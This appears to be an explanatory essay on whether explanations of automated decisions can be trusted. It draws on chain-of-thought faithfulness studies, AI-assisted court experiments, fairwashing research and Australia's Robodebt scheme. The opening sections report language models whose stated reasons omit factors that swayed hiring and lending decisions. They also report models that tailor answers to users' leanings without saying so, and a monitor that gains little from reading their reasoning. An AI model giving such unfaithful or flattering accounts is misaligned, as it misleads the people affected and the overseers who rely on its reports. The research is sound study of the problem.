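Arcuschin and colleagues looked for facts that influenced a language model's decisions about people but that its reasoning rarely mentioned. They used 1,336 pairings of a résumé with a job description, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. One language model suggested facts that might matter, such as the applicant's gender, and the researchers then generated two versions of each application that differed in that fact. They flagged a fact if it significantly shifted the tested model's decisions and that model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

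All seven models tested had at least one such influence. In hiring, five favoured women and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people, typically by 3 to 5 percentage points. In lending, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when their application mentioned a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. For one pair of applications with identical finances, it gave reasons that would each look sensible alone, treating the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the refusal and as outweighed by good credit in the approval.

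The models date from 2025. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that the rewritten applications may have differed in unintended ways, which could affect the apparent direction of a bias. They also leave it to others to decide whether an influence is improper, since good English may be a fair requirement for some jobs. Mentioning an influence also doesn't prove that a model's explanation is honest. In loan cases, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote that an applicant's background was irrelevant, which counted as a mention whether or not the background had affected the result.

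The recruiter's own views may be another hidden influence, since many assistants can now search a user's email and files before answering. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompts revealed the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in a document supposedly fetched by a search tool. When the answer matched those leanings, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to them.

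All 15 models stated this less often when the information came from a fetched document than when it came from the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for the Chinese model GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, from the American institute AI2. Models also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when they received a summary. Instructing them to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between message and document in seven models but widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often tailored their answers to the user's message without saying so.

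Gema and colleagues then tested whether another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, could detect tailored answers. Given one tailored and one untailored answer, it would pick out the tailored one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting it also read the chain of thought improved this by at most two percentage points. A council should therefore not expect much protection from having a second model read the first one's reasoning.

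### Whether everyone gets an equally good reason

A language model could give two candidates the same decision but explain it in very different letters. In Veldanda's study, each of the 80 cases came in two versions that differed only in the person's apparent gender, race, age, religion or a combination of these. With five models, this gave 400 pairs of explanations. Veldanda reports significant disparities on all eight of his measures, including length, tone and reading difficulty. However, he tested only whether the absolute difference within each pair was above zero, and letters about two Christian men with different names would probably differ too. The study does not compare pairs from the same group, so it cannot show how much of the difference is due to group membership.

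Differences that show which group received more explanation are better evidence, but they are less consistent. Explanations about women averaged 17 words longer than those about men. Muslims received about one and a half fewer distinct reasons than Christians, but this result comes from only eight cases run on five models. Explanations about racial minorities were two words shorter than those about white people, which could easily be chance. Veldanda also told two of the models either to ignore personal characteristics or to explain every decision equally well, but neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length or tone.

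A candidate who receives two reasons has less to contest than one who receives four, though a longer letter is not necessarily better, and nobody asked readers to judge these letters. The council could compare letters across groups to check whether some groups receive fewer reasons, but letters of equal length and courtesy could still all be false.

### People misreport their reasons too

Human recruiters cannot reliably explain their own thinking. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right several times as often as the one on the far left, and gave reasons such as the quality of the knit. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied its influence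 when asked.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining their behaviour often do not observe its cause. They rely on general beliefs about which reasons are plausible, so outsiders tend to offer the same explanations. People are right when the plausible reason happens to be the real one. Later, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographs, then secretly handed them the other one. Most did not notice, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Veldanda's models similarly explained decisions they had not made.

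The law nevertheless usually accepts the reasons an official states. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court held that the Secretary of Agriculture should not have been questioned in court about how he reached a decision on stockyard fees, and that courts should not probe an official's mental processes. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, such questioning would often produce only another plausible story.

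### A reason as a commitment

Stated reasons can be valuable even when they are poor evidence of what someone was thinking. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports, so whoever gives it commits to applying it to other cases. If the recruiter rejects one candidate for having supervised staff for only two years, she should also reject the next candidate with two years' experience or explain the difference. If she interviews the second candidate without explanation, the first has a strong argument for a fresh decision. This is so even if the recruiter's real motive was dislike of an accent, because she cannot easily act on that dislike while applying the stated rule to everyone.

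Giving reasons also opens an official's decision to review. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), US courts have generally upheld a federal agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time. A court can then ask whether those grounds are lawful and whether the evidence supports them. The protection is limited, because a vague reason such as "poor fit" commits a recruiter to almost nothing. Courts also still consider real motives. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the US government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived.

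Generating a reason does not commit a language model to following it in later decisions. In a typical hiring system, the model assesses each application separately, and the letter to one candidate has no effect on the next decision unless someone puts it into the prompt. Without that commitment, a model can be inconsistent, as the two treatments of the same debt ratio show. A model also cannot lose a job or appear before a tribunal.

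The council can be bound, however, and it can test its commitment more thoroughly than it could with a human recruiter. Say 60 applicants had supervised staff for less than three years, and the model recommended interviewing 15 of them. The council would have to explain to the rejected candidate why the model recommended those 15. If they all had a qualification that made up for the missing experience, her letter should have mentioned it. If they had nothing relevant in common, the reason in her letter was at best incomplete. The council can also change a fact in her application and run the model again several times, whereas it can't rerun a recruiter's original decision. To do this after a complaint, it would need to have kept the prompt and still have access to the same version of the model.

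Holding the council answerable in this way requires a rule that treats the letter as the council's own statement of reasons, so that the council cannot blame the model for an inconsistency. Public bodies in many countries must already treat like cases alike. A private employer usually has more freedom, and outside discrimination law it may be able to reject one candidate for a reason it ignores in another.

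The recruiter can also adopt the reason herself. If she reads the application, agrees that two years is too little and rejects the candidate on that ground, the letter states her reason, whatever produced the draft. If she signs the letter without checking, she adds no more than Uber's reviewers in Kraków did.

### When a simplified reason is enough

No letter could describe the billions of calculations behind a recommendation, and the candidate would not want one that did. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that a much simpler account is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified. It should explain the system's decisions as we explain people's actions, through beliefs and wants, and it should match the system's behaviour well enough for us to predict what the system would do with other inputs. He borrows the first idea from the philosopher Daniel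 Dennett, who argued that we can usefully treat a chess computer as wanting to win without looking at its circuits.

Zerilli compares this to a local council that bans tall buildings. A note of the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority would be far more useful than scans of the members' brains at key moments before the vote. He also cites an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation "It took snow as a sign of a wolf" leaves out nearly everything about the network, but it shows at once that the classification was unjustified.

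The snow example succeeds because researchers had tested the system from outside. A language model's own account of its decision has not passed such a test. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that most models wrote nearly the same reasoning when they gave opposite answers to the same question. Two texts supporting opposite answers were 96% as similar as two supporting the same answer, with GPT-4o the clear exception. Reasoning that barely changes when the answer does cannot help anyone predict the answer, so it does not meet Zerilli's second condition.

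Zerilli took machines' good faith for granted because he assumed they were too unsophisticated to have deceptive motives. He was writing about networks that produce classifications or risk scores, and the assumption is less safe for models that write letters. The candidate is misled whether or not the model intends to deceive. Young's results do not establish such an intention, and he suspects that training is responsible, because it may reward a good answer without rewarding a complete account of it.

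Zerilli's standard for prediction is also too low for a letter to an individual applicant. He asks that an explanation predict the system's outputs significantly better than chance, and no worse than human explanations predict human decisions. A rule based on debt and credit history might correctly predict 950 of a lender's 1,000 decisions. If religion decided some of the other 50, the rule would still summarize the system well, but it would give those applicants a false explanation. A letter to an individual should meet the stricter condition Zerilli sets elsewhere, that the factors cited must have been "in fact operative".

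It is also close to what the CJEU required in CK's case, which was an account of the principles "actually applied". Under that standard, the council's letter may leave out the mathematics and any facts too minor to have affected the result. The letter is false if the candidate's two years of experience played no part in the rejection, and seriously misleading if it omits a factor, such as her name, without which the outcome would have been different.

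A rule can predict a model's scores well while citing a fact the model didn't use. Zerilli discusses a model that predicts reoffending from criminal history and age, both of which are correlated with race. An explanation citing race might predict the model's scores accurately even though race was not one of its inputs. He considers such an explanation misleading but valuable, because it reveals a pattern. Under the CJEU's standard it would be false. A truthful letter would name criminal history and age, and an auditor could report the correlation with race separately.

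The council can check much of this by changing the facts in the application. If the model still recommends rejection when the application shows five years of supervising staff, the stated reason is in doubt but not refuted, because the candidate may also lack a required driving licence, and either shortcoming might have been enough. The council would then have to add the licence and vary the experience again. Testing for omissions is harder because the council has to guess what to change, but it could start with names, religion and writing style, which Arcuschin and colleagues found to matter. A council that cannot run such tests should not present the model's text as the reason for a rejection. The recruiter can still read the application herself and decide on grounds she is willing to apply to the next candidate.

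## AI in court: explanations that win acceptance

A rejected candidate who finds the council's letter reasonable may drop her complaint, even if the reason it gives is false. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin measured a similar effect among people who imagined losing in court. Explaining the AI that assisted the court made them trust an unfavourable ruling more and feel less inclined to appeal, according to *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release of 10 November 2026. Whether this effect is desirable depends on whether the rulings are correct.

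### The Dublin experiment

In one study, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received no explanation, another read how the AI worked (a process explanation), and the rest read how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation).

On a seven-point scale, the intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with a process explanation and 4.33 with an outcome explanation. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and emotional confidence in it from 2.72 to 3.60. If the answers had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which is common on such scales, explanations lowered the intention to appeal by slightly more than half a standard deviation and raised confidence in the process's reliability by almost one, which would be substantial effects. But the average participant who received an explanation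 still leaned slightly towards appealing, and people's answers about an imaginary case only roughly predict what they would do after losing a real one.

The two kinds of explanation differed by only 0.13 points in their effect on appeals, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. This is odd if explanations work by informing people about their own case. Suppose a court orders a tenant to pay £1,200 for three months' unpaid rent, although she paid for April in cash and has the receipt. The court might give her a process explanation, telling her that the software compares her papers with earlier cases and that a judge reviews its recommendation. Or it might give her an outcome explanation, telling her that bank records show no payment for March, April or May. Only the outcome explanation would show her that the court had missed her April payment.

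Participants who received an explanation felt more respected, which the researchers say accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. These percentages come from comparing people's answers to different questions, so they don't prove that feeling respected caused the trust. But older research makes the idea plausible. In a 1990 study by E. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, an experimenter set a goal for students to work towards. Students who could give their opinion rated the procedure as fairer than those who could not, even if they gave it after the experimenter had announced the final decision.

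A chance to speak before the ruling is worth more than an explanation afterward, because the tenant could produce her receipt. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, found that people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human judge, but that a hearing and a more interpretable decision each narrowed the gap. A hearing can make a ruling more accurate as well as more acceptable, while an explanation given afterward can make it more acceptable without correcting any errors.

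The paper behind the press release appears to be *Explanation matters*, which law professor Brian Barry presented at a workshop in 2025, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Professor Brian Barry*. Barry also leads JUDGEASSIST, a five-year project to develop principles and technical standards for AI tools that assist judges. According to Trinity College Dublin's *About the Project*, it aims for courts to introduce such tools only when judges, lawyers and the public trust and accept them and consider the process procedurally just. This is a sensible minimum, but a bad system could also meet it if explanations raise trust in good and bad systems alike.

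### Which appeals disappear

In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of what the public wants from AI decisions, one American participant called an explanation the foundation of an appeal. Another pointed out that it might show there was no reason to appeal. Both are good uses of an explanation, but the first leads to more appeals and the second to fewer.

Imagine 1,000 people who lose in court, 100 of them wrongly. The figures below are invented.

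| Explanation | Appeals against sound rulings | Appeals against wrong rulings | All appeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 540 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 600 |
| Reassuring | 360 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 400 |
| Informative | 320 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 400 |

In a survey, people's intention to appeal would fall by the same amount with either explanation. But the reassuring explanation leads 20 people to accept wrong rulings they would otherwise have challenged, while the informative one leads 20 more people to challenge wrong rulings.

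A court might defend even the reassuring explanation because it prevents 180 hopeless appeals, which would cost money and cause months of worry, though it also prevents 20 deserved ones. But the harm falls on the 20 people with deserved appeals, and a successful appeal can also expose a fault that affects other people's cases. This tradeoff might be tolerable in disputes over small sums, but it would be very hard to justify where people could lose their homes or their liberty. A court that knows only that appeals have fallen can't tell whether it is making this tradeoff.

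How often AI-assisted rulings are wrong also matters, but there is little evidence on this. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review covering the UK, found no study of how AI affected the people whose cases it had helped to sort, advise on or decide. Evaluators had relied on reports of time saved and on satisfaction with the output.

Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* reports that Oisin Suttle of Maynooth University and David Lillis of UCD staged simulated legal contests before AI judges, whose conclusions depended substantially on the arguments they received. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* explains that AI advocates argued real appeals in Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States on which the original judges had disagreed. Suttle accepts that a judge should be open to persuasion, but a skilled advocate should not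 be able to sway the result regardless of the merits. An AI judge swayed by the better advocate could also give a convincing explanation for its ruling, drawn from that advocate's arguments.

To tell whether an explanation informs people or only reassures them, researchers would have to vary whether the ruling is correct. Half of the participants could receive a ruling containing a mistake they could find in their own papers, such as the missing rent payment. Within each half, some would get no explanation, some a real one and some an empty one. The useful measure would be how much more often participants appeal wrong rulings than sound ones. Split decisions like those in Suttle and Lillis's test would not be suitable, because the mistakes have to be beyond dispute. Participants should also write down their grounds of appeal, since some will challenge a wrong ruling for reasons unrelated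 to the mistake.

### Reasons with nothing in them

The case for including an empty explanation goes back to *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), by the psychologist Ellen Langer with Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz. The paper describes an experiment with 120 people who were about to use a photocopier. Someone asked to go first, giving no reason, a real reason (being in a rush) or a "placebic" one, which has the form of a reason but no content ("because I have to make copies"). The table shows how many people agreed.

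| Request | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 pages | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| 20 pages | 24% | 24% | 42% |

For the small request, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Popular accounts often omit the second row, where the empty reason made no difference. The groups in the first row were small, so the famous effect is the difference between 9 of 15 people agreeing and 14 of 15. In a partial replication in 1985, Valerie Folkes found that people were less willing to agree when the reason was something the requester could control, which suggests that they were paying attention to what they heard.

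The evidence from AI systems is mixed too. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Malin Eiband and colleagues, 2019) tested a program that recommends meals. People who received placebic explanations reported about as much trust as those who received real ones, but with only 30 participants in three groups, the study could have missed a fairly large difference. In a study by Mahsan Nourani and colleagues the same year, by contrast, participants used software that classified images and highlighted the supposedly relevant parts. They underestimated the software's accuracy when the highlights made no sense to a human.

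People therefore do not accept every apparent explanation, but they seem most likely to accept an empty one when little is at stake or when they cannot tell that it is empty. The Dublin effect might shrink in real cases, where losing is expensive, or it might persist because few litigants could tell whether a paragraph about software has any content. The process explanation in Dublin may not have been empty, and a description of how a court uses AI can be a fair reason to trust the court somewhat more. Dublin had no group that read an empty explanation, so we cannot tell how much of the rise in trust came from the content.

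### When the explainer has a stake

The explanation may be written by the court service, which wants fewer appeals, or by the company that sells it software, which wants to keep the contract. Like the bank in the loan example, the company could choose a comparison that truthfully ranks the tenant's missed payments above her postcode.

Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues described a more serious form of this problem in *Fairwashing* (2019). Fairwashing means giving the false impression that a system respects ethical values such as fairness. They showed that a simple, readable model can often match most of an unfair black box's decisions while looking considerably fairer. If the owner presents the simple model as an explanation, readers see a sensible set of rules while the black box keeps making unfair decisions.

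In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed law students explanations of a system that used race and gender to make bail decisions. Some explanations matched the system's decisions closely but mentioned only acceptable factors correlated with race and gender. Students who read these were much more willing to trust the system. They had legal training and were considering a familiar kind of decision, so an ordinary defendant would probably not have done better.

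Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that such explanations do not serve their legal purpose when the giver and the recipient have opposing interests, like a lender and an applicant it refused. A company answering a complaint wants the explanation that is easiest to defend. Because a complex model has no single correct explanation, the recipient cannot show that the company picked the wrong one. An outside examiner needs access to the model to check the explanation properly, but an examiner with full access can test the model directly and hardly needs the explanation.

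This is a strong objection to any duty that a company can satisfy with an explanation it chooses. It does not apply to a model simple enough to read or to a plain statement about the case. For example, who selects the explanation does not change whether the bank records show a payment for April.

Lawmakers could limit companies' freedom to choose by prescribing one method for everyone, but Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a designer can build a discriminatory model that looks harmless under SHAP or another popular method. It would be safer to let someone other than the company choose the questions. The tenant, her adviser or an independent examiner could ask what the software would have recommended if the receipt had been in the file, and the company would still have to answer truthfully.

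Explanations can also become flattering without anyone intending to mislead. Suppose a court service tests ten versions of its letter and keeps the one with the highest satisfaction and the fewest appeals. The service has no way of knowing whether it has kept the most informative letter or the most reassuring one. If reassuring letters are easier to write than informative ones, it has probably kept a reassuring one.

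### Whether people find the mistake

Studies have often found that explanations make people more likely to agree with an AI, whether it is right or wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021) tested people who judged the tone of reviews and answered questions from the law school admission test with an AI system's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's answer, even when it was incorrect. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues) used a game and a simulated radiology task. Explanations saved time and often improved accuracy, but they did not reduce people's tendency to follow the AI too readily, and sometimes increased it.

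Asking people what they think of an explanation does not show how it affects their decisions. In two online experiments that Zana Buçinca and colleagues published in 2020, people's trust in an AI system and their preference for it did not predict how well they made decisions with it. In a study of intensive care doctors, the doctors' ratings of explanations also had no connection with the effect on their prescriptions.

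A court should therefore test whether an explanation helps people find mistakes in a ruling. It could give 100 people a ruling with an error in it and 100 others a correct ruling, then count how many in each group say they found an error and point to it. If adding the explanation raises the first number from 20 to 60 and leaves the second at 10, it helps. If both numbers rise to 60, it has only made people suspicious. The errors should come from real rulings that appeal courts have overturned on plain questions of fact, because errors that researchers invent may be easier to spot.

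The tenant can recognise a mistake about her own rent, but not a misreading of housing law or a model that treats cash payments as suspicious. To find out whether an explanation exposes legal mistakes, the court should test it on the advisers who would read it for her. No letter is likely to reveal the fault in the model, so an examiner has to look for it across many cases. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) ask whether people can judge at all if an explanation describes what the software did, and whether training would help them.

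Satisfaction still has some value. People who have lost a case deserve courtesy, and they may not read a letter they find insulting. If two letters reveal errors equally well, the court should send the one people prefer.

Courts could also use their own appeal records to compare explanations. In the invented example, 60 of 600 appeals (10%) concerned wrong rulings before the court explained anything. The share stays at 10% (40 of 400) with the reassuring letter but rises to 20% (80 of 400) with the informative one. If the court randomly chose which letter each person received and appeal judges corrected the mistakes, the difference would appear in the number of successful appeals. The letter might also persuade the appeal judges, so they should review some of the rulings without seeing it.

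## Robodebt: whether explanation can stand in for accountability

A letter explaining a court ruling helps the tenant who lost only because an appeal judge can correct the ruling. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government pursued hundreds of thousands of people for unlawful welfare debts under a scheme known as Robodebt. The scheme used no machine learning and its central rule required only division to follow, so it is a good test of whether explaining a system is enough to hold anyone to account for it.

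### A rule that fits in a sentence

Australian benefits for students and unemployed people depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually gave only a total for a longer period, often a year. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services divided that total evenly across the fortnights in the period and treated the average as the person's income in each one.

Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the next 13. She truthfully reports that she has no income. Her employer's tax record lists her as employed for the whole year, so averaging gives her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight. If benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above $150 a fortnight, the department concludes that it overpaid her by 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $425 a fortnight, or $5,525 in all, although she owes nothing.

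Her neighbour earns $1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claims benefit for the same 13 fortnights and reports no income. He does owe $5,525. The tax office has a total of $26,000 for each of them, so the total is a reason to ask questions but can't show which of them owes money. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, notes on the blog Austaxpolicy that the assumption of steady earnings is especially poor for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

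According to the Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by cutting later benefits and seizing tax refunds. A public inquiry later heard evidence from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

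### The explanation Deanna Amato received

Deanna Amato's lawsuit forced the government to concede. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), she worked at a café and began a full-time course in February 2012. She then received Austudy, a student benefit, and reported her pay for each fortnight.

Five years later, the department obtained the café's figure for her annual pay, $24,811. It wrote to an address she had left in 2014, then telephoned on two consecutive mornings and left messages. Less than an hour after the second call, an officer decided that she owed money. The calculation divided her annual pay by 366 days, multiplied the result by 14 to get $949.05 a fortnight, and replaced every amount she had reported with that figure. The debt came to $2,924.28, plus a $291.10 penalty because she had not replied. In September 2018 the department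 took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87. She found out from her accountant four months later.

When Amato rang the department in February 2019, its manual required staff to give "a full and thorough explanation of the decision" and to correct any error they found. An officer found that the calculation included a fortnight for which the department had not paid her. The department reduced the debt to $2,504.42 and sent her a schedule of its calculations. The schedule accurately explained the calculation, and a specialist could have seen from it exactly what was wrong. Seven weeks later, Amato agreed to pay in instalments.

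She sued in June 2019 with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. The department used its legal power to ask the café for her pay records only after she sued, and they arrived within a week. The records showed that the department had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $3.81 in another and by $482.83 in an earlier one. The department waived the $1.48 and returned her money.

The government conceded the case that November. The Canberra Times' *irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* quotes the judge's order, which states that there was "no probative material" to support the assumption that Amato had earned the same amount every fortnight. The penalty and the seizure of her refund were also unlawful.

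### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that benefits legally depended on actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply with the law. A minute to ministers in February 2015 said new legislation would be needed. By March, officials had prepared a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was required. A Cabinet committee approved it, and the government expected the budget package containing the scheme to save $1.7 billion over five years.

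Critics were publicly attacking averaging by the end of 2016. Wilkie, an MP, says in his statement *royal commission blows lid on robodebt* (2023) that he raised the alarm with ministers and the Ombudsman in 2016. Whiteford also warned about averaging in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, ruled in numerous cases that averaging did not prove a debt.

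The department paused the scheme in January 2017 and resumed it after the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, reported in April that it was operating consistently with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official at the Department of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The government abandoned averaging as the sole basis for debts only after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the process were unlawful. Carney (2019) points out that legal experts had explained three years earlier why Robodebt was legally and mathematically wrong.

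### What followed the concession

In November 2020 the government settled a class action without admitting liability, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021). The court approved the settlement in June 2021. It provided $112 million on top of refunds of the debts. Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the $112 million as interest.

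A royal commission, an independent public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. It disclosed thousands of documents about the scheme, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled. The documents supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. Two members of the class action tried to appeal against the first settlement, and the government agreed to a second.

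Beach approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026. The government must pay up to $548.5 million, made up of $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million in legal costs and up to $60 million for administration. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

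Most of the new settlement money has not been paid yet. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028. The court awarded $35 million of the compensation to a company that helped fund the litigation. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the funder has appealed.

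Few individuals have faced consequences. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading the Ombudsman and the other by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. The commission found no corrupt conduct by four others, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet. It did not refer either of the two officials for prosecution, because a criminal court could not use key admissions they had made to the investigation.

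### What clearer letters would have changed

| Failure | What happened | Would a clear letter have cured it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation | The first letter did not make the averaging clear | Yes |
| Law | The department used average income where the law required actual income | No |
| Burden of proof | People had to disprove debts that the department had not established | No, though they would have known what to disprove |
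| Response to warnings | Officials continued despite legal advice and tribunal rulings | No |

The first letter to Amato listed her employment dates and annual pay and warned that the department might apply them to her record. Few people would guess from the letter that the department planned to spread the pay evenly over the year.

A better letter could have said, "We have assumed that you earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year." The woman in the example would have seen the error at once, and many people like her might have had their debts cancelled early. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) was right to recommend that the agency explain its processes in plain language.

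She would still have had to find proof. The scheme covered income as far back as 2010–11, and few people keep payslips from a café job for five years. The department had the income figures people had reported at the time, but its manual let officers rely on them only after verifying them in a conversation with the person. Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019) argued that this reversed the burden of proof, because the law allowed the government to demand a debt only if it had a rational basis for concluding that one existed. The Royal Commission found that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money" (quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023).

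Better letters might even have prolonged the scheme. People in the Dublin experiment who received an explanation were less inclined to appeal, and a reassuring paragraph about tax records could have persuaded some Robodebt recipients that the department must be right.

### What an explanation supplies and what it can't

Accountability in Bovens's sense requires a forum that can judge and impose consequences, whereas the schedule gave Amato only information. The officer who checked her debt worked for the department and followed its manual, and so could correct a date but had no authority to reject averaging.

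Robodebt had independent forums, but each lacked either authority over the whole scheme or reliable information about it. The tribunal could cancel a person's debt, but the department went on applying the same rule to everyone else. The Ombudsman could examine the whole scheme but relied on officials for an honest account. Cabinet could have refused to approve the scheme, but the proposal it received concealed the averaging.

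The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-instance rulings on social security, and that the two departments bring important rulings to the attention of senior officials. It also recommended that department heads and their staff have a legal duty to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman. A tribunal that can only decide individual cases is much more useful if someone has to respond when it repeatedly rejects the same rule.

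The Ombudsman's mistake also shows why explanation matters to accountability. An investigator who receives a false account of a system may approve the system, and that approval protects it from other critics. So officials must give the forum a truthful explanation, even if the people affected need much less detail. But that explanation cannot make the forum independent or give it the power to cancel the debts.

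### When an explanation might be enough

Explanation can sometimes take the place of a forum by putting an organization's reputation at risk. Bovens counted bad publicity as a possible consequence. Suppose a supermarket's software charges loyalty-card holders twice for milk. A customer asks why her bill is so high, and when the manager explains how the software calculated it, she points out the mistake. The company fixes the software that evening because it doesn't want to lose customers, and a tribunal would only have delayed the fix.

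This works because the customer can recognise the mistake, the explanation is true, the manager can get the software changed, and the company loses more from the mistake than it gains. Amato's debt met some of these conditions. The date error broke the department's own rules, and the department corrected it. But averaging was department policy, and ending it meant losing the promised savings.

The risk to its reputation also put less pressure on the department than it would on a supermarket. Welfare recipients cannot switch to another provider, and a government can fight back against criticism. The Royal Commission, in a passage quoted by Beach, found that the human services minister had used recipients' information in the media to distract from the scheme's problems, and called this an abuse of power. The scheme survived almost three years of bad publicity. The publicity probably still helped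 by drawing in lawyers and academics, but the government conceded only when a judge was about to decide.

Robodebt may have been an extreme case, and most officials probably want to get things right. For a misread form or a wrong date, an explanation and an apologetic phone call are usually better than a hearing. But an organisation is least likely to correct itself when it profits from the mistake or has adopted it as policy. A person who receives an explanation can't know which kind of mistake she is dealing with, so she needs to be able to appeal to someone independent, even if most people never do.

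### The work that falls on individuals

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017) against a "transparency fallacy", the belief that giving people information will enable them to protect themselves. They feared a right to explanation could become "something that fobs off data subjects with a remedy of little practical use" (quoted in Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, *Lost in Translation*, 2023). Each person must ask for the explanation, understand it, spot the error, find the evidence and pursue a complaint, and those with the most at stake often have the least time and money to do this.

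If each of the 433,000 people had spent five hours examining their debt, together they would have used more than two million hours to find the same mistake. A lawyer could have found it by reading the rule once, as government lawyers did in 2014.

Even compensation under the 2026 settlement depended on people registering for it. About 125,000 did, fewer than a third of the number who had unlawful debts, although the two groups do not match exactly. One objector, quoted by Beach, noted that the first settlement had not required registration and that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise that this one did.

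Yet Amato sued successfully two years after the Ombudsman had cleared the scheme, and two former recipients later reopened the first settlement. Individual rights are therefore a valuable backup when an authority is careless or officials deceive it. But Amato had free legal help, which wasn't available to hundreds of thousands of others. Edwards and Veale's worry is a good reason not to rely mainly on individual complaints, but it doesn't justify taking away the right to complain.

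### Reasons designed for human decision-makers

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that the law developed the duty to give reasons with human decision-makers in mind. An official who must justify a refusal to the person affected may think harder about it, because she does not want to look foolish or unfair. That pressure does not exist for software, so requiring it to explain a decision does not improve the decision. They also doubt that explanations generated by software do much to respect a person's autonomy or help her contest a decision. Such explanations can work well at building trust in the system, whether or not the system deserves it.

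The people who design the software can feel embarrassment, which the objection overlooks. In Robodebt, automation meant that the officers who had to explain debts had not chosen the rule, and the officials who had chosen it did not have to defend it to Amato. One remedy is to require designers to give reasons before a scheme starts. The Royal Commission recommended this for Cabinet proposals, saying they should state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on the question.

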